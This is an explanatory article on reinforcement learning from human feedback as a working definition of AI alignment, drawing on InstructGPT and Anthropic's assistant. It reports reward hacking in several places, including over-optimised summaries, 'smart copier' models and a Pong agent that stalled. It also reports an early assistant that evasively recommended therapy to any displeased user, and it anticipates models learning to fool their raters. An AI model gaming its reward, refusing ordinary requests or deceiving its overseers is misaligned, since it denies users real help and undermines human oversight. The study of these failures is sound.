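# Human ratings as a definition of AI alignment: helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and the critics

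## How a language model is trained on human ratings

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. This definition doesn't specify which people, or what counts as wanting. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at the AI company OpenAI defined alignment in a way they could measure. They counted a language model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and checked this mainly by having about 40 paid contractors say which outputs they preferred. They also used judgements of the same kind to train the model, InstructGPT, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, developers train a model to produce outputs that score well on a learned prediction of human preferences.

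A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. This process doesn't take a user's wishes into account, so someone who types "How do I get red wine out of wool?" may get an answer, or may get three more questions about laundry, because many web pages are lists of questions. Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they started from, did better when the prompt opened with a few worked examples, but the user had to supply them.

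### Imitating written answers

The first step of RLHF is usually called supervised fine-tuning. People write good replies to a range of prompts, and the developers continue training the model on those replies, again by predicting the next token. For InstructGPT, this set covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors who wrote the replies.

Training a model to imitate human demonstrations helps a good deal, but it has limits. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three. The training objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as an unexpected synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. Finally, when the model is in use, it has to continue from its own earlier words, which drift away from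 the human-written text it learned from.

There is a further limit that no amount of careful writing removes. People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In the second step, raters (people whom developers pay or recruit to judge outputs) look at several replies to the same prompt and indicate which are better. Each judgement of one reply against another is called a comparison. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine replies at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

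Asking raters to compare outputs avoids most of the problems that arise when they score each output out of ten. An earlier OpenAI team, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), tried scoring and report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that two good raters often used the scale differently, that many scores bunched at values such as 7 and 8, and that raters' standards drifted as the model's outputs changed.

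The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons. It is typically a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. To connect numbers with choices, the method borrows an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

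$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of reply A, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

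Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. In words: take the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made, take the negative logarithm, and average over all comparisons. InstructGPT's version also divides by the number of comparisons per prompt.

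Suppose raters compare replies A and B one hundred times and favour A in 70 of them. If the reward model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 3, it predicts that raters will prefer A 95% of the time. The loss is then very low on the 70 comparisons but very high on the other 30, and the average rises to 0.95. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the predicted probability equals the observed 70%, which happens at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the demonstrations written by contractors averaged 0.

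Each entry in $D$ holds a prompt, a winner and a loser. The loss has no term for who made the comparison, so the fitted gap between two options is 0.85 whether a hundred people would each choose the first 70% of the time, or 70 of them would always choose it and 30 never would. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random, but they used the same rate for everyone. They also let people mark two options as impossible to compare, and left those judgements out of the data.

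### Optimising against the score

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model generates a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. No human needs to look at these replies, and InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no ratings.

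The quantity that the language model learns to maximise is the score minus a charge:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gave before this step began. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over the model's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. InstructGPT's final version added another term to maintain the model's skill at predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had lowered its results on some standard language tests.

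According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores mean little outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue passages of fiction cheerfully, using an automatic classifier of product reviews in place of human raters. The model produced strings of exclamation marks and happy-sounding fragments such as "easily easily easily".

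Stiennon and colleagues ran a more careful version of the experiment with a reward model fitted to real comparisons. They trained a series of summarisers under penalties of different strength and asked raters to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's predictions diverged from the raters' actual preferences, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. For example, the over-optimised summary of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics barely keeps the gist. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea for help and an obscene description of some policy.

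How much the penalty restrains the model depends on β, and the mathematics gives a feel for the size of the effect. For a fixed reward and a fixed β, the best possible policy (the technical term for the model's rule for choosing outputs) has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model produces replies A and B from the earlier example, whose scores differ by 0.85, equally often. With β = 1, the optimal model produces A 70% of the time and B 30%, matching the raters' preferences. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 4,800 times as often as B. (Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries, though with rescaled scores.) Real training runs stop short of the optimum, sometimes by a wide margin. Still, training can make a model almost always give a reply that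 only a modest majority of raters preferred.

### From backflips to summaries

Before human ratings were used to train language models, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used them to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games. They wanted a method for tasks where nobody could write down a good numerical goal. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. With 700 comparisons, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score, on eight simulated robotics tasks. The seven Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the agents had learned substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. A more telling result came from a task with no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a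 person less than an hour.

The same paper reports an early case of a reward model going wrong. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, and none as the agent improved, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first trained the agent to imitate expert play and then improved it with a reward learned from comparisons, because an agent that starts by acting at random gives people little worth comparing. InstructGPT also learns from demonstrations before it trains on a learned reward.

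Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Their raters chose the best of four outputs. It took only 5,000 choices to make the model's continuations more cheerful or more vividly descriptive, and raters preferred the results to the original model's in 86 to 88% of cases. Summarising went less well. After 60,000 choices, the models had become "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4%. Copying does keep a summary accurate, but the researchers concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers intended, probably in part because checking for copied text is fast. In another run, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward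 and the KL penalty overnight. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model learned to write fluent prose that was almost entirely sexually explicit.

Stiennon and colleagues responded mostly by managing the raters better. They sent out comparisons in large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and tracked agreement. By the end, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned by imitation alone. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length reduced the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model's score by only about five points. The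 reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the edit 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

It is much less clear what a rater should prefer in a general assistant's responses than in a summary, because the assistant has to answer medical questions, write jokes and decide how to respond to a request for a bomb recipe. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, defined an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They said they chose these criteria because the three are "simple and memorable" and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI.

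In the paper, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects a badly conceived request. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is candid about what it can and cannot do, and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory and refuses to aid dangerous acts, though the paper notes that what counts as harm varies across people and cultures. It calls all three criteria at least somewhat subjective and holds whoever deploys the system responsible for how alignment is defined.

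In an appendix, Askell and colleagues relate "helpful, honest and harmless" to a more general idea of alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. An assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group will probably share most of that group's rankings. They leave several questions open, including whether the relevant rankings are based on people's preferences, idealised preferences or wellbeing, whether those people are users, developers or humanity, and how to combine rankings that differ. They do not expect certainty on any of these questions, but warn that training a model may implicitly favour some answers.

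Their own experiments relied largely on prompting and on fitting preference models to existing data. Anthropic first fully applied RLHF to the criteria in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team collected two separate sets of comparisons. For one, raters asked for help with a task and picked the better reply. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and picked the worse reply. A reward model trained mainly on either set did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on a mixture performed adequately on both. The team skipped fine-tuning on written demonstrations and largely set honesty aside because they believed other techniques might suit it better. They mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A month earlier, Ouyang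 and colleagues had given their raters written instructions, with "truthful" in place of "honest".

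## What InstructGPT counted as an aligned model

When Ouyang and colleagues replaced "honest" with "truthful", it was one of several cases in which they measured something different from their stated goal. They disclosed all of these substitutions, and most had a practical reason. The choices also mattered outside research, because OpenAI was already selling access to the models. In January 2022, two months before the paper came out, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were the new default on the company's API, the service through which other businesses use its models.

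### From a user's intention to a rater's label

The team's stated aim was a model that acts as its user intends, a goal it took from a 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues. A user's intentions can be explicit, such as wanting an answer of two paragraphs or less, or implicit, such as not wanting false or abusive text. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so the team used three criteria that Askell and colleagues had proposed. These criteria can conflict with what the user intends. For example, a harmless model would not help someone who wants to write abusive messages to a colleague.

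Ouyang and colleagues considered a model helpful if it followed instructions and also worked out what someone wanted from a pattern, such as a list of questions and answers that breaks off after a question. They measured this mainly by which output raters preferred. But the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and raters saw the text without knowing who had sent it or why. The researchers acknowledge that a rater could interpret a prompt differently from what the user meant. Their sample prompts, which they modelled on real ones, include "start with where" and a request to look up "cowboy" on Google. Raters skipped prompts when the task was very unclear, and they marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test set.

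Honesty was even harder to measure, because it depends on whether a person believes what they say, so someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is still honest. Testing a model for honesty would mean comparing its output with its "belief", and the team considered the model too opaque for that. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. Raters marked invented content on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied. The team also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They conceded that the two measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

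In the NeurIPS version later that year, Ouyang and colleagues made the substitution in the definition itself. They call their models aligned if they are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and credit this definition to Askell and colleagues, who had written "honest" instead of "truthful".

For harmlessness, the researchers first had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. A toxic paragraph could do damage if a company's chatbot produced it, but a developer building a toxicity filter might need thousands of them as examples. The raters instead answered narrower questions, including whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class, or contained sexual or violent content.

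The full form had eleven yes-or-no labels and a quality score from 1 to 7. All the labels for harm except appropriateness for a customer assistant applied so rarely to customers' prompts that the team could not find statistically significant differences between models. Most of the evidence about harm therefore had to come from separate test sets, which the team chose for their toxic or stereotyped material.

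### What raters had to weigh

The team revised its instructions throughout the project and published an excerpt from the version used for the final evaluation. It asked raters to favour clear language and to look for the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. Raters also had to keep an international audience in mind, for example by not assuming that "football" meant the American game. They were to mark outputs down for rambling, repetition and unwarranted assumptions about the user's situation.

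The main worked example for truthfulness is a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good output rejects the premise, while a reply that the matter is "not totally clear" is misleading. The researchers defined harm broadly to include injury, abuse, bad real-world advice, and damage to property, the environment and institutions that people's wellbeing depends on.

When the criteria conflicted, raters were usually to rank the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. They were to put the more helpful output first only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law, therapy or lending. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters ranked the one more likely to harm the end user lower, or marked a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline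 cases, the researchers told raters to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who is trying to help.

Almost anyone can apply this test, which is an advantage. It also judges alignment by the standards of customer service. Those standards suit a product that businesses build on, but they are less suited to a request for a bleak short story or a sarcastic song. Requests for new text, such as stories, adverts and lyrics, were the largest category of customers' prompts, at 45.6%.

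These rules applied when raters evaluated the finished models. While the same raters were producing the training data, the researchers had told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ranking helpfulness lower would have required the team to decide when a model should refuse a request. Acceptable risk varies by application, and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. The team left those decisions to later work. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because "this is what we really care about".

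So OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on one ordering of the criteria and judged InstructGPT's alignment by another. If a user asked for a convincing testimonial for a fake cure, a rater had reason to favour the best-written testimonial in training but a refusal in the evaluation. Such conflicts were probably uncommon in the data, since only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model carried a label for sensitive content, and this may be why the reversal did not spoil the overall results. Still, the resulting models do what the user asks in most cases, even if it could cause harm in the real world, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

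### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired its contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so they screened candidates in four ways. They checked how closely each candidate agreed with them on which passages were sensitive, and on how to rank outputs. They graded replies that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. They also asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because the researchers could not legally hire by demographic group.

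The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and rankings, and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective. Two of the four tests therefore selected people who judged as the researchers did, before those people had compared any outputs for the training set.

Information about the raters comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered. Of these, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, with the rest spread across seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. These figures give only a rough idea of who did the rating, because more than half of the contractors did not answer and 22% of those who did is about four people.

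The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between two replies at random. Confusing instructions do not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, since all 19 survey respondents agreed or strongly agreed that it was clear what they had to do.

Different patterns of disagreement can also produce the same agreement rate. Two raters would agree about 73% of the time if, on every prompt, each had an 84% chance of picking the more popular reply, because $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. The rate would be about the same if raters agreed completely on 45% of comparisons and chose at random on the other 55%.

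The researchers also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without screening them, and used none of their judgements for training. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The result provides no evidence that screening made raters more consistent with one another, though screening also had other purposes.

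### One rater for most comparisons

Usually, only one of the team's 40 contractors ranked the replies to a given prompt, because paying for several opinions would have cost more. All the comparisons from that ranking therefore expressed one person's view.

When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the training data, learning peculiarities of those examples that did not carry over to new ones. Keeping all the comparisons from one ranking in the same training step solved the problem.

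The averaging happens when developers fit the reward model. Suppose one rater prefers the crueller of two jokes about lawyers, while another prefers the gentler of two jokes about accountants. The reward model has one set of parameters for both raters, so if such choices balance out across the data, it will learn to score cruel and gentle jokes about equally. Its scores average the preferences of whoever happened to receive prompts of a certain kind, weighted by how many each person completed.

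Most comparisons have only one rater's opinion, so the developers can't look up where their raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that several opinions per example could help identify areas where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. Even then, they add, the average preference may be the wrong thing to aim for. For instance, if a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

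The researchers also encouraged raters to mark ties between outputs of similar quality, but dropped those ties when they trained the reward model. The model therefore learned the size of the gaps between scores only from pairs in which a rater had a definite preference. If a rater puts output A first, B and C level, and D last, the ranking yields five of the six possible comparisons, and the judgement that B and C are equally good is lost. A loss function that included ties could have used that judgement to pull the two scores together.

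### What the raters preferred

Measured by raters' preferences, the main measure, the gains were large. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's output 85% of the time (±3 percentage points). This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix designed to make it follow instructions. To be fair to GPT-3, two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the reward model's scores to choose among them. The team also repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, in case prompts written for InstructGPT favoured the newer model, and the results hardly changed.

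The training behind these results was cheap by comparison. It took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, against 3,640 to train GPT-3 in the first place. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day.)

The team also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. InstructGPT beat these versions in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively, partly because such collections favour tasks with answers a program can check, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

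The evidence on truthfulness was positive but less consistent. On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters preferred its outputs to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

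The comparison with the supervised model, which had only imitated written answers, fits less well with the idea that raters' preferences track all three criteria. The results table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* lists the rate of invented content as 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the supervised model. The paper's 21% pools three sizes of model, which may account for the difference from 17.2%. Training on raters' comparisons therefore appears to have more than doubled the rate of invented content, yet raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the supervised model's 73% of the time.

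The two figures can both be right, because closed-domain tasks were only 11.8% of test prompts. Length may also play a part, since the written demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, and a model that learns to write briefly has fewer chances to make things up. Either way, a higher overall preference did not guarantee improvement on every criterion.

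The results for toxicity and bias depended on the instructions the models were given. The researchers had the models continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that often lead to offensive text, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. They did this with no added instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible.

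The InstructGPT researchers measured bias using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They calculated the relative probability each model assigned to the two versions and expressed it as entropy, which is 1 bit if the two are equally probable and close to 0 if one is much more probable. For example, a split of 96% to 4% gives 0.24 bits. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were as follows.

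| Test | Model | No instruction | Respectful | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, mean toxicity (lower is better) | GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| | InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |
| Winogender, entropy in bits (higher is less biased) | GPT-3 | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| | InstructGPT | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| CrowS-Pairs, entropy in bits (higher is less biased) | GPT-3 | 0.410 | 0.362 | 0.353 |
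| | InstructGPT | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.205 |

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, by the team's count. With no instruction, the two models were similarly toxic, and when the researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic. Human ratings confirmed the first two findings. The pattern makes sense for a model that had learned mainly to do as it was asked.

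InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and when instructed to be respectful, it was more biased by the entropy measure. The researchers suspected that instructions made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not those choices were stereotypes, and entropy can't distinguish this general certainty from bias.

Some of the remaining mistakes may have come from the rating process. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed some possibilities, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned that preference.

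The model also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Raters had instructions to mark down such answers, but the researchers think few training prompts contained a false premise, so raters rarely had a chance to apply the instruction.

### Did the model learn only its own raters' tastes?

The raters in the main evaluation came from the same team that had supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have scored well because it had learned the habits of those 40 people. But held-out raters, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did.

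In a second test, the team divided the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and checked how well it predicted the choices of the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group slightly less often, at 69.6%. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice could.

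Both tests are good evidence against the narrow worry about 40 individuals. They are much weaker evidence about other populations, because all these people came through the same two suppliers, and those in the second test had passed the same screening and used the same guidance. Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out experiment preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour. Later studies address that question with much more varied raters.

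### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues ask in a heading of their paper whom they were aligning the model to, and their answer is narrower than the phrase "human preferences" might suggest. They had aligned it partly to the raters, whose preferences reflected their instructions, their employer and their being paid. They had also aligned it to themselves and, through them, to OpenAI, since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They say that nobody yet knew how much different instructions or a different interface would change the model.

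Customers also had an influence, because they supplied the prompts. A customer may want something from a model that isn't good for the customer's own users, and the paper gives the example of a business that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. The customers were also not typical of the people language models might affect. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the group was skewed towards the company's own networks.

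The researchers claim that the technique can align a model to a specific reference group for a specific application, but they explicitly do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They think no system can match everyone's preferences at once, or make trade-offs that everyone would endorse. They raise the option of a model that different groups could adapt to their own values. But someone would still have to decide which groups to represent, and a model that suits one group can affect people outside it. The researchers chose inferred user intention as their target "for simplicity", and they leave open whether instructions, ideal preferences, interests or values would be better.

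Given these caveats, the 85% figure shows only that one group of people, applying one company's instructions to one set of customers' prompts, strongly preferred the new model. Whether the model is aligned in any wider sense depends on how much weight those people, instructions and prompts deserve.

### How Anthropic's version differed

Bai and colleagues trained an assistant on the same criteria but changed almost every part of the procedure. Their raters were also the users. They talked with a model about anything they liked, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose one to continue with. The raters therefore did not have to guess what a stranger meant by a prompt, but people paid to invent tasks may not want what ordinary users want.

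The team gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Raters could show how strongly they preferred a reply. The team discarded the weakest preferences, much as OpenAI had dropped ties, and treated the rest as equal.

Anthropic relied less on screening and instructions. It began with US workers who had earned the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It then reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. The team guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not select anyone for agreeing with the researchers. It later hired some raters through Upwork.

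The team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checking. Raters were still told that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they noticed that raters often preferred replies with broken web links.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time, which the team called poor. InstructGPT's 72.6% is not comparable, because it measures how often raters agreed with each other. Closer comparisons are the 75% agreement with researchers that OpenAI used as a soft cutoff when hiring raters, and the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reached on summaries after managing their raters much more closely. Anthropic's figure is well below both, but it comes from only about 320 examples. The team suspected these were unrepresentative,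 because its reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Some disagreement with the researchers was also to be expected, since the team had let raters interpret the criteria themselves.

Keeping the helpfulness and harmlessness data separate exposed a problem that a single overall preference might have hidden. Some early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to the harmlessness data. Raters had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request. Refusing was easy to learn and scored well, so "harmless" had in effect come to mean something close to "evasive", which nobody intended. The team reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and recommended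 that others have raters choose the better reply.

Honesty remained the weakest of the three criteria. Anthropic had earlier written a set of test comparisons to illustrate them, and its reward model picked the intended reply in 86%. It was confidently wrong in three cases, all of them failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know. The other reply is fluent and detailed but gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model strongly favoured the second. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback will no longer penalise a model's errors properly once they become subtle enough, and that developers may not want to rely on it for honesty.

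Raters preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers, whom Anthropic had hired to write model answers, about 56% of the time. The researchers advised caution because many of the writers' prompts were easy.

In a footnote, the team specified that an aligned assistant had to meet the three criteria "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally", and not just in its behaviour in some limited contexts. Raters who compare replies see only behaviour, and the team worried that its training might align models merely "on the surface". Its results gave some support to this worry. After training, the assistant expressed more positive sentiment towards every racial and religious group the team tested, but its gender biases still correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language model.

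## The case for ratings as a working definition

Anyone who rejects ratings as a measure of alignment needs a replacement, and nobody has an adequate formula for a general assistant. A program can count words or check a sum, but it can't easily tell whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it said it had trained on human preferences because the problems it wanted to solve were "complex and subjective" and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. Raters can judge without a formula. One person taught a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour just by recognising which attempts were better.

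Jan Leike, who led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe, had expected the problem to be harder. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) recalls that advanced AI once seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would learn to win but know little about human values, so developers would have had to build an objective from nothing and also teach the agents how people think. Language models already learn much of this from their training text. For Leike, the work on summaries was the first convincing evidence that developers could train a language model towards a "fuzzy" goal. In theory, learning what people value should be like learning to recognise a cat in a photograph, but before that work it was unclear whether optimising for something so vague would succeed in practice.

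### Judging and producing

Leike argues more generally that judging work is usually easier than doing it. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists also believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12, three for each of four reviewers. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate for so little effort. It is less impressive if most papers are rejected, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because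 they overlook the same things. Still, the figure suggests that a short review gives some real information about months of work.

Leike also gives counterexamples. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check what is in them without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor products. Judging also gets harder when someone has built the work to deceive, or when the judge can't test it. If a program might contain malicious code, a reviewer can't simply run it, and rewriting it may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

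The strength of the argument for ratings therefore depends on the task. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, notes that most tasks on the company's API weren't very hard for people to supervise. A rater can choose between two advertising slogans in seconds. Choosing between two explanations of a point of tax law takes much longer, and a rater who doesn't look anything up may be no better at judging an explanation than at writing one.

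### A score to improve

Ratings also gave researchers a way to test whether their ideas worked. Before then, Leike says, conceptual alignment research had no better sign of progress than the opinions of other researchers, who mostly disagreed. He thinks a problem becomes much easier to solve once researchers have a basic system that works, even badly, and a way to measure whether a change has improved it. With preference scores, the InstructGPT team could change the data mix or the training method and see which model people preferred.

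Ouyang and colleagues make the same argument for working on existing models. They admit that a team working this way doesn't directly face the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. But the team does learn things it would not have thought to test. For example, some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not noticed from running the model on public benchmarks.

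Leike accepts that the score misses many unsafe responses, and he expected models to learn eventually to fool the people rating them. He argues that developers can still usefully optimise a flawed measure for a while, as long as they replace it before the flaws dominate. Ratings are a *working* definition of alignment in this sense. It is hard to know when to stop using them, because the score may keep rising after it has stopped being informative, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries.

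### What it cost

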